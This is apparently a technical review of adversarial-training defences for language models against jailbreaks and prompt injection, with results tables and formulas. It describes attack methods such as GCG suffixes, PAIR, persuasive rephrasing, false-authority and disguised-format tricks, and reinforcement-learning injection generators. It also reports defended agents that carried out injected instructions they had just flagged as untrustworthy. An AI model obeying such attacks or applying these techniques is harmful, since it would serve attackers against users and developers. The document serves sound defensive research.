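An attacker who appends $m$ tokens to a request, from a vocabulary of size $V$, has $V^m$ possible suffixes. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't improve a suffix through arbitrarily small changes. GCG uses the gradient to roughly estimate which token swaps are promising, then runs the model on many of them to see which ones work. Embeddings, however, can change by any amount, so a single backward pass through the network gives the direction in which to move all their values at once.

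*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation needed for its method with that for R2D2, a model another team trained against GCG. Each training attack took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for R2D2, and 10 of each for the new method. Xhonneux and colleagues put the reduction in computation over a whole training run at a factor of at least 299. One weight update took 26 minutes for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for the new method, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

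An altered embedding usually corresponds to no token, so nobody could type the attack. Training on altered embeddings is therefore useful only if the resistance it builds carries over to attacks that can be typed.

### Continuous adversarial training

The 2024 algorithm, called continuous adversarial training (CAT), starts from a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The refusal is always the same short apology. Write $E(x)$ for the embeddings of the request. The attacker adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of the $i$-th token, subject to a size limit:

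$$\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average size of the model's embeddings. A ball that small around one token's vector will seldom contain the vector of another. The search then takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)\bigr),$$

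where $\eta$ is the step size and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives an answer. Each step makes the harmful answer more likely, and the algorithm pulls back any $\delta_i$ that leaves its ball. With the perturbation held fixed, training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{refusal}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{harmful answer}}\;-\;\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{ordinary data}}.$$

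The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable, and the second falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable. Cut-off values keep training from pushing either term too far. The third term uses ordinary requests $x_u$ and good answers $y_u$ from a public chat dataset. Without this term, a model can reduce the loss by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO replaces the ordinary data with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour.

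This is close to the min-max objective, except that the search targets one particular harmful answer, whereas the attack on an image classifier looks for any error.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with real text, using 40 requests from HarmBench. The protection carried over to these text attacks. On the Zephyr model, PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak for another, succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and on 40% against R2D2. A Phi-3 model trained with CAPO withstood every attack in the main tests. The same fine-tuning without the perturbations did not improve robustness, so the gains came from the perturbations. PAIR still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3 and Mistral.

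They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and proposed using embedding attacks, which take less compute, as a stand-in for GCG. A correlation that high with the reported p-value ($p=0.0075$) implies only four data points, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

Such training can teach a model to judge a request by its phrasing instead of its content, which may be the study's most useful finding. The harmful requests in the training data were nearly all blunt commands. R2D2 learned to refuse blunt commands, even a request for a story, but would answer both harmless and dangerous questions when the user phrased them politely. CAT models showed the same weakness to a lesser degree. Standard multiple-choice tests missed it because testers usually run them without chat formatting.

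### Perturbing rephrased requests

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) changes where the search starts. CAT searches a small ball around the embeddings of the original request, but a persuasive rewording of that request lies outside the ball. MixAT therefore has a language model rephrase the request using one of 40 known persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased version. By default, half the training batches start from rephrased requests and half from plain ones.

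The team tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests, using the plain harmful request and six kinds of jailbreak. They then measured the share of requests on which at least one of these seven attacks succeeded, which they call the at-least-one attack success rate. This rate can be far above the average for the individual attacks. Against Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, the individual attacks succeeded on between 0% and 70% of requests, about 23% on average, but at least one succeeded on 82.5%.

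The table gives the at-least-one rate for six models and the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model answered before and after MixAT.

| Model | Undefended | CAT | Rephrasing only | MixAT | Harmless questions answered, before and after MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% | 98.8%, 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 52.5% | 99.2%, 55.2% |
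| Llama-3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 98.0%, 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 94.4%, 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 99.2%, 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% | 98.8%, 47.2% |

The combination helps because the two kinds of training protect against different attacks. On Llama-3-8B trained with CAT alone, GCG's gibberish suffixes succeeded on 7.5% of requests and PAIR on 70%. With training on rephrased requests alone, GCG succeeded on 52.5% and PAIR on 22.5%. With MixAT, which combines the two, GCG succeeded on 22.5% and PAIR on 2.5%. Embedding perturbations therefore protected against GCG, which was not used in training, but did little against persuasion until the training data included persuasive requests. PAIR was not used in MixAT's training either, but its attacker model argues its way past refusals and probably uses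 many of the same 40 strategies, so it is harder to judge how new PAIR was to the trained model.

Training MixAT on Zephyr cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. MixAT cost less than CAT partly because it trained for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training mix lowered Zephyr's at-least-one rate further, to 7.5%, but raised the cost to about $80.

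Nasr and colleagues argued that developers should refresh the attacks during training, but only by analogy with images. Dékány and colleagues tested this on language models by training a version of MixAT on fixed attacks, generated beforehand on the original model. The at-least-one rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and roughly doubled, to over 50%, on Llama-3-8B. Refreshing the attacks therefore matters, at least for MixAT.

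The last column of the table shows a serious drawback. After MixAT, Llama-3-8B refused or failed to answer three in five harmless questions that sounded dangerous. CAT models did about as badly, whereas models trained only on rephrased requests still answered between 72% and 94%. Zephyr trained with a version of MixAT that perturbed only rephrased requests answered 93.6% and had an at-least-one rate of 12.5%. This suggests that perturbing plain requests causes much of the over-refusal, but the result comes from a single training run, and three runs of standard MixAT with different random seeds ranged from 62.8% to 88.4% on the same questions.

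Attack results also vary by chance. When the team attacked the same CAT model three times, its at-least-one rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. MixAT's rate varied less, from 12.5% to 17.5%. On all 240 suitable HarmBench requests, with GCG left out of the attacks, the rate was 6.7% for MixAT and 56.2% for CAT, so the gap between the two methods is much larger than the noise. None of these tests involved an attacker who had studied MixAT, and the team writes that adversarial training remains vulnerable to people who devise strategies beyond the training space.

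Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how training weighs its examples. CAT and MixAT minimise the average loss, so a rare request on which the model fails badly counts for little. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average of the adversarial loss $L$ with

$$T\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp(L/T)\bigr].$$

For large $T$ this is close to the ordinary average, and for small $T$ the worst examples dominate. The algorithm adjusts $T$ during training. WARDEN cut the average success rate of four types of attack on 40 requests from 44.1% to 20.6% for a CAPO-trained Mistral. One version reached 0% on Llama-3-8B, but that model answered only 65% of a set of simple, harmless requests.

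### Too few kinds of natural prompt

MixAT's developers had to choose the rewordings. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this choice is the weak point of the whole approach. Adversarially trained models still fail when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language. These prompts are ordinary sentences that the training set lacked, and nobody optimised them against a particular model.

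They say a model can fail because the search around each training prompt was too weak or because the prompts cover too little of what people write. CAT addresses the first problem but takes its prompts from a small fixed list.

To get more prompts, Hu and colleagues work backwards from harmful answers. They give the start of a harmful answer to a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, and have it fill in a request that could have led to that answer. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it has no direct way to find the prompt behind a given answer. They call the procedure inpainting, after the technique for restoring missing parts of a picture.

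For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B wrote 1,000 prompts. The team tried them all on the model they meant to defend and kept the 16 that drew out the most harmful replies, 1,600 prompts in total. They then ran CAT on those prompts. The full method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,y)\Bigr]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}.$$

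Here $y$ is now the harmful answer, $p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for that answer, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ contains CAT's refusal and harmful-answer terms. The last term penalises any change in the model's output on ordinary chats. The team effectively removed the size limit on $\delta$ and set the attack's strength by the number of steps, 20 or 40.

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench. The table shows the share of behaviours on which each attack succeeded at least once against Llama-3-8B. Best-of-N tries 1,000 random distortions of spelling and capitalisation, the direct attack repeats the plain question 1,000 times, and inpainting tries 1,024 prompts generated by the diffusion method.

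| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

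DAT has by far the lowest figure in the last column. The gap was even wider on Qwen2.5-14B, at 18% for DAT against 75% for MixAT with GCG. But nearly all of the advantage comes from inpainting, the technique also used to generate DAT's training prompts. The test used behaviours from a different collection, but the attack family was one DAT had trained on. Against GCG and PAIR on Llama-3-8B, DAT did slightly worse than MixAT with GCG. The test suite also leaves out the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the work, so it remains unclear how much DAT helps with them.

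Hu and colleagues answer part of this. They present inpainting as a way to sample natural prompts rather than as one more trick. The prompts it found for Llama-3-8B were more varied than those from GCG or Best-of-N and worked on other models much more often. If a broad sample of natural prompts beats every earlier defence, those defences were missing something. This is a fair argument for using inpainting to test defences, but a defence trained on prompts from the same generator needs a different test.

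The ablations support the diagnosis more clearly. Training on 16 diffusion prompts per behaviour instead of 1 lowered the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, the rate was 61%, worse than with a single good prompt, so the number of prompts alone doesn't explain the gain. Wide coverage isn't enough either, since Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of behaviours after training on diffusion prompts without perturbation.

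The paper also includes a theorem, which assumes that the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and that the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. This difference is measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Under these assumptions, the expected losses on real and diffusion prompts differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. They can never differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, and Hu and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon$. In practice they also keep only the 16 most effective prompts, which changes the distribution the theorem covers.

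In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowness to the target answers rather than the prompts. They examine latent adversarial training, a relative of CAT that perturbs the vectors in a model's hidden layers, and say DAT has the same fault. Each search pushes the model towards one prepared harmful answer, usually plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code or replies in other languages. Their alternative uses no prepared answer. It adds several perturbations at an early layer and measures how far each one moves the vectors at a later layer. It favours perturbations whose effects are large, consistent across requests and different from one another, then trains the model to refuse under all of them.

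### Why embedding perturbations might protect against text

Two theoretical papers try to explain why training against some attacks can also protect a model against different ones at test time. Both study a simplified problem called in-context regression. The "prompt" is a series of $N$ worked examples, each a vector $x_i$ with the answer $y_i=w^\top x_i$, followed by a new vector $x_q$. The weights $w$ change from one prompt to the next, so the model must infer the rule from the examples to predict the answer for $x_q$. The model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear functions. An attacker alters some of the examples to spoil the prediction.

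Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, put an embedding matrix $W$ in front of this model. During training, the attacker may move each *embedded* example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead moves the last $M$ *original* examples by up to $\rho$, which stands in for an attack on the text. They prove that the expected error under the test attack is at most

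$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$ after training, that is, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. With these values held fixed, a larger $\epsilon$ in training means a lower bound on the damage from changes to the input. The connection is plausible, since $W$ turns every change to an original example into a change to its embedding, and the model has trained on changes of that kind.

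In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, increasing $\epsilon$ shrinks every prediction towards zero if $W$ stays fixed. A model that always predicts zero is immune to altered examples because its output doesn't depend on any examples. Its error is constant, which is why the $O(1)$ term never goes away. This is the regression counterpart of a chatbot that refuses everything, and the bound alone can't show whether a model has this problem or is usefully robust.

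Very large and very small singular values both weaken the theory's bound, so Fu and Wang modified CAT to penalize the spread of the singular values. Results on six real models were mixed. Vicuna's score on a test of answer quality rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the quality score fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. They also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it had in the original CAT runs, which could by itself make a model more useful and less robust. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for the theory.

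### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in attacks

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, had used the same regression problem to study how long adversarial suffixes need to be when training on real text. Longer suffixes tend to be stronger jailbreaks, but they also take more time and memory to generate.

In their version, the attacker appends altered examples to the prompt, $M_{\text{train}}$ of them in training and $M_{\text{test}}$ in the attack. With $d$ for the length of each example vector, the error under attack is at most

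$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

Only the last term depends on the suffixes, through the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If attack suffixes become 100 times longer, that term stays the same when the training suffixes become 10 times longer. This describes how the two lengths scale and does not mean that training on 10-token suffixes protects against 100-token ones. The factor $N^2$ can also make the bound very loose.

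The team then trained five language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, using text rather than embeddings, and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with the ratio on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rates of the suffix attacks by at least 30% in every setting. On Vicuna, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

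The pattern was less reliable for other ways of generating suffixes. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for one unseen suffix attack and zero for another, though training still held success rates to 50% or less. PAIR, which rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix, succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones. Longer training suffixes evidently did little to protect the model against rewritten requests, and the square-root rule does not predict how well training works against a new family of attacks.

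### From linear regression to deployed models

Both proofs also assume that the examples follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and that the model's weights start from a special symmetric arrangement. In both, training minimises a simpler upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself is too hard to analyse. The short-suffix result also requires the suffix's length to be at most proportional to the length of the rest of the prompt, and the embedding result requires embeddings with no more dimensions than the original examples.

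The researchers justify the comparison with language models by analogy. If each token is a vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, swapping one token for another moves the input a distance of $\sqrt2$, a bounded change like those in the proofs. The analogy works reasonably well for a suffix, where an attacker replaces a fixed number of placeholder tokens, but less well for a persuasive rewrite, which can change every token and the length of the message. The harm also differs, since a regression attack makes a predicted number less accurate, while a jailbreak gets the model to produce particular content.

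So neither bound gives a deployed model's attack success rate, a safe suffix length or a sufficient value of $\epsilon$. The proofs partly explain why training on impossible inputs helps at all. How much it helps a real model must still be measured by experiment, and the experiments here only cover models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Those experiments also all concern jailbreaks. For prompt injection, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) searches for attacks in real text. During training, an attacker model proposes and refines injections, and the defended model trains on the strongest of 240 candidates. This cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta SecAlign, though the paper describes such training as requiring a lot of compute.

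## Do new jailbreaks reuse old techniques?

Hu and colleagues attributed failures of adversarial training to training prompts that cover too little of what people write. Developers may not have to cover every possible wording, because people can phrase a jailbreak in endless ways while drawing on what may be a fairly small number of tricks. A model that learned to handle each trick might resist attacks that nobody has written yet.

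Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this view in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They hypothesized that new jailbreaks are "largely recombinations of adversarial skills from previous attacks", tested this on the attacks in 32 papers published over two years, and concluded that a few earlier techniques can account for a later attack. If they are right, new families of jailbreaks are rare.

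### Splitting an attack into techniques

Suppose a quiz show tells its chatbot to keep tonight's answer secret. One user asks for a story in which a retired quizmaster remembers the answer. Another claims to be the show's producer and asks the chatbot to spell the answer with one letter on each line. The first attack uses fictional framing, and the second uses a false claim of authority and a disguised output format. A third user then asks for a story in which the first letters of the sentences spell the answer. The wording is new, and so is the combination of fiction with a disguised format, but both techniques appeared in the earlier attacks.

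Dabas and colleagues automated this kind of analysis. He and colleagues later adapted it from jailbreaks to prompt injection for PIPETTE, and the steps and formulas below follow their version.

First, a language model reads each successful attack and writes one or more records. Each record contains the name of a technique, a quote of the passage that uses it, and an explanation of how the passage misleads the target. The explanation leaves out the particular task, so an attacker posing as a producer and one posing as a bank manager get much the same explanation.

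Thousands of attacks yield many near-identical explanations, and some explanations blend several techniques. To compress them, an embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, so that explanations with similar meanings get similar vectors. These $N$ vectors, scaled to length 1, form the columns of a matrix $X$. Sparse dictionary learning then looks for a much smaller set of $K$ vectors that can approximately rebuild them all:

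$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}\qquad\text{with } \lVert d_k\rVert_2\le 1 \text{ for every } k.$$

The columns $d_k$ of $D$ are the dictionary's entries. Each column of $\Gamma$ lists how much of every entry goes into rebuilding one explanation. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vectors. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the amounts in $\Gamma$, weighted by $\alpha$, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. An explanation of the third quiz attack might be rebuilt as 0.7 of fictional framing, 0.6 of disguised format and nothing else. Without the limit on the length of $d_k$, the algorithm could reduce the penalty just by making the entries huge and the amounts tiny.

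At this stage, an entry is only a list of numbers. To describe it, the algorithm finds the few original explanations that best rebuild it, and a language model summarises them. The algorithm then merges entries whose descriptions are nearly the same.

### Scoring a later attack

With the dictionary fixed, the method can measure how well it accounts for an attack it has not seen. A language model writes the new attack's explanation, the embedding model turns this into a vector $x$, and the algorithm solves

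$$\hat\gamma=\arg\min_{\gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert x-D\gamma\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\gamma\rVert_1 .$$

The entries with the largest amounts in $\hat\gamma$ are the candidate explanation. A numerical fit alone would be misleading, since loosely related entries can pick up some weight even when the real technique is missing. A language model therefore reads the attack alongside the descriptions of those entries and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain it. The explainability score is

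$$\text{ES}=\frac{\text{rating}-1}{4},$$

so it runs from 0 for an attack the dictionary doesn't explain to 1 for one it explains fully.

Dabas and colleagues found that explanations of unseen attacks kept improving as the dictionary covered more techniques. They then used the dictionary in a training method called Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). ASCoT trains the model on many combinations of techniques, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses individual past attacks. A dictionary of 50 techniques, for example, would allow 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so training can only sample the combinations and the model has to generalise to the rest.

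According to Dabas and colleagues, ASCoT substantially improved resistance to unseen jailbreaks, including ones spread over several turns of conversation, and kept wrongful refusals low. They attribute the gain to the variety of techniques covered, "not just data scale", which leaves some role for quantity. But a thousand rewordings of the quizmaster's story would presumably teach a model little about false producers. Since then, He and colleagues have used the explainability score to steer an automated red-teamer towards techniques it hasn't yet tried.

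### Training on one kind of attack at a time

A direct way to test for transfer is to train a defence on one kind of attack and test it on others. *ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a different kind of defence, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adjusts 20% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each of these heads, a small trained function multiplies the output by a number between 1/5 and 5, which it recomputes at every token of the prompt. Training determines which heads to adjust and how strongly.

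The training sets were tiny, with 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. For the harmful prompts, the target response was a refusal modelled on those the undefended model already gave. The team tested five open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on 235 prompts for each of nine attack types, counting plain harmful requests as one type. The table gives averages over the five models, and its last column shows how often they wrongly refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

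| Harmful prompts in training | Rejected, all nine types | Rejected, human-written jailbreaks | Rejected, PAIR | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 71.2% | 57.2% | 48.9% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 11.1% |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 11.4% |
| Equal mix of the three | 96.6% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 10.1% |

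Each average includes the type used in training, but this matters little. Models trained only on plain requests still rejected an average of 96.1% across the other types. A more serious weakness is that six of the nine types, including GCG, are automated searches that use the model's gradients to choose tokens, so the overall average mostly reflects one broad family. The columns for human-written jailbreaks and PAIR are better evidence of transfer to new families, and they also show large gains.

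AttentionSwitch, trained on plain requests alone, still answered 98.5% of ordinary harmless instructions, so blanket refusal doesn't explain these rates of rejecting attacks. When Obidov and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole model on the 30 mixed examples, it rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of the harmless instructions.

The experiment supports transfer but doesn't particularly support the idea that old techniques explain it, because the plain requests contained no jailbreak techniques. The undefended models already refused about 90% of those requests, so AttentionSwitch may have worked by strengthening an existing tendency to refuse, which many kinds of jailbreaks suppress. Circuit Breakers is based on similar reasoning and targets what different jailbreaks have in common inside the model.

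Variety did not help here either, as the mix of three types did worse overall than the same number of human-written jailbreaks alone. Using four times as many mixed examples raised the rejection rate from 96.6% to 99.1%. This is almost the reverse of what Dabas and colleagues found. Both results can be right, because a defence that mainly amplifies refusal has less need to learn individual techniques, and results from a set of 15 harmful examples don't reveal much about larger sets.

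### The same defence against adaptive attacks

The attacks behind those figures did not adapt to the defence. Obidov and colleagues also ran adaptive tests, in which GCG optimised its suffixes against the defended model and PAIR revised its prompts using that model's replies. They again trained the defence on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless prompts, so the results can be compared with those of the plain-request version in the table.

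On average, the models rejected 85.2% of the adaptive attacks. GCG's success rate rose from 4.4% in the static test to 11.1% in the adaptive test, and PAIR's rose from 6.2% to 18.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR succeeded 1.7% of the time with static prompts and 21.7% with adaptive ones, not far below the 28.5% for the undefended model. Most of the apparent protection against PAIR on that model therefore disappeared when the attacker adapted to the defence.

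Across all five models, the defence still cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 40.8% to 14.8%, a useful reduction. However, the attacks were not especially strong. GCG succeeded on only 9.4% of prompts against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, so this test provides little evidence about whether a defence would withstand a better search.

A second held-out test has the same limitation. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. The researchers trained it on three attack families and tested it on a fourth, leaving out each family in turn. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average and flagged no harmless prompts. The held-out techniques were new to the detector, but all four families have the same aim, which a detector can learn to recognise. The attacks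 were also static.

### Could a dictionary explain anything?

A dictionary of jailbreak techniques could explain any new attack if its entries were broad enough. The entry "misleads the model about the situation" would cover all three quiz attacks and nearly every other jailbreak, but it wouldn't help a developer decide what to train on. Explaining an attack after the fact is informative only if the attack might not have fit any entry.

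Some of the steady improvement that Dabas and colleagues observed with larger dictionaries would be expected even if attackers shared few techniques. Adding an entry to an existing dictionary can never worsen the best numerical fit, because the algorithm can leave the new entry unused. The language model's rating could fall, but a longer list gives the search more chances to find entries that sound relevant. The score with a small dictionary is more informative, especially when compared with the score from a dictionary of the same size made from ordinary persuasive writing, such as advertisements.

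He et al.'s results for PIPETTE show that the score can at least come out low. They built dictionaries from attacks found by an automated red-teamer and scored them on ChatInject, a family of injections that imitate the chat's formatting. The dictionary built from attacks on Qwen3-4B scored about 0.20, an average rating below 2 out of 5, and the one from attacks on Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.35. Dictionaries from a more varied search scored about 0.60 and 0.77. So the score distinguishes between collections of attacks, and a large collection can still leave a later family mostly unexplained.

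The language models that produce the records and ratings are a weaker point. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the ratings against human judgements. A language model also writes the explanation of each new attack, and it may describe an unfamiliar trick in familiar terms. That would remove the novelty before the explanation is compared with the dictionary, making the score too high.

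The choice of attacks also matters, because people who publish jailbreaks read one another's papers, and their attacks would share techniques even if many others remained undiscovered. The 32 papers are good evidence about how attack research has developed, but weaker evidence about an attacker who works alone and publishes nothing.

### Explaining an attack is not resisting it

A model can still be vulnerable to an attack that a dictionary explains perfectly. Meta SecAlign's retraining on delayed injections comes close to this case. The training and test attacks shared the same parts, so a dictionary built from the training set should have explained the test attacks almost completely, yet the retraining helped only slightly.

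Recognising an attack may not be enough either. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETA, a defence that trains an agent to write down, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains an attempt to redirect it. RETA stopped most attacks, but in some of the failures the agent wrote that the injected instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. The team suggests this happened because training rewarded the outcome of the whole task and did not check whether each action followed from the reasoning before it.

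The same paper directly compares explainability with attack success. The team divided an automated search for injections into five phases, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested each one on ChatInject. They scored each phase's training attacks against a fixed dictionary of known techniques, with lower scores indicating less familiar attacks.

| Search | Familiarity of training attacks, first to last phase | ASR on ChatInject, first to last phase |
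|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for success only | 0.797 to 0.860 | 20% to 25% |
| Also rewarded for new techniques | 0.777 to 0.659 | 50% to 20% |

Within each search, defenders trained on less familiar attacks were more robust, as Dabas and colleagues' hypothesis would predict. The pattern did not hold across the two searches. The two first-phase defenders trained on almost equally familiar attacks, yet ChatInject succeeded 20% of the time against one and 50% against the other. The defender trained on the least familiar attacks was only as robust as the first defender from the ordinary search. Something besides coverage evidently matters a good deal, and the link between familiarity and robustness remains tentative because it comes from two searches on one small model.

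AttentionSwitch was trained on plain requests, which contain no jailbreak techniques to put in a dictionary, yet it resisted most static jailbreaks. Covering a technique in training is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for resisting it. The explainability score can help a developer choose training data, but it can't replace testing the trained model with attacks.

### What would count as a new technique

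RETA's training procedure treats a successful attack as new if its explainability score is below 0.5, which means a rating of 1 or 2. Whether an attack counts as new therefore depends on the dictionary used. By the average scores for PIPETTE, ChatInject was new relative to the dictionaries built from the narrower search but mostly explainable using those built from the more varied one.

Whether a jailbreak counts as new also depends on how finely the dictionary divides techniques. An entry for "misrepresents who is speaking" would cover both the false producer, which uses a plausible claim, and ChatInject, which uses imitation formatting. For training purposes, a sensible test of an entry is whether training on some of its attacks protects the model against the others. If training on false producers doesn't protect the model against imitation formatting, the two should have separate entries,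 even if their descriptions are similar.

A team could test the hypothesis more strictly by freezing a dictionary and a model trained on its combinations, waiting for other people to publish new attacks, and scoring those attacks before trying them. If the hypothesis is right, few attacks will score low, and the high-scoring ones will mostly fail. If high- and low-scoring attacks succeeded equally often, the dictionary would describe jailbreaks well without explaining much about what makes a model resist them.

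Some known attacks already seem hard to describe using a dictionary of techniques. A language model asked to explain how one of GCG's gibberish suffixes misleads its target may do little more than note the odd characters. In the quiz example, a patient user could deduce the answer by asking a long series of innocent yes-or-no questions. None of the three techniques in that small dictionary describes this attack, because no single message is suspicious.

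New model abilities can also create weaknesses that earlier attacks had no reason to exploit. A delayed injection is useless against a system that answers only once, but it became practical when models began to act over several turns. A dictionary built only from attacks on single replies would probably have had no entry for it.

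## When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

If variety of technique matters more than the number of attacks, a developer could collect thousands of successful injections and gain little from training on them. The PIPETTE study by He and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested this. They ran two automated red-teamers against the same models, retrained the models on the attacks each red-teamer found, and then attacked the retrained models. In three of four comparisons, the model trained on the larger set of attacks was easier to hijack.

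### How the two red-teamers learn

The red-teamers were RL-Hammer, from Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, and PISmith, from Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*. Each trains a language model to write injections, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each malicious goal, the attacker writes a group of candidate injections and tries them all on the target. A candidate's reward $r_i$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its score is

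$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes candidates with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one candidate in 16 succeeds, it scores about 3.9 and each failure scores about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing, which happens constantly against a well-defended model.

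RL-Hammer gets around this by attacking an easy target and a hard one together, with partial reward for beating just one. PISmith gives extra weight to rare successes and adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. The bonus applies only when entropy has fallen below a set level, and its strength is

$$\beta(\bar r)=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\quad\text{for }\bar r<\tau,$$

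and $\beta_{\text{base}}$ once the average reward reaches the threshold $\tau$. The attacker therefore explores widely while it is failing and much less once it has found something that works.

Both are strong attack tools. RL-Hammer succeeded on 98% of test cases against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. PISmith trained on 100 examples from one dataset, then attacked an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign on 13 datasets. Its single attempts succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for unmodified GRPO.

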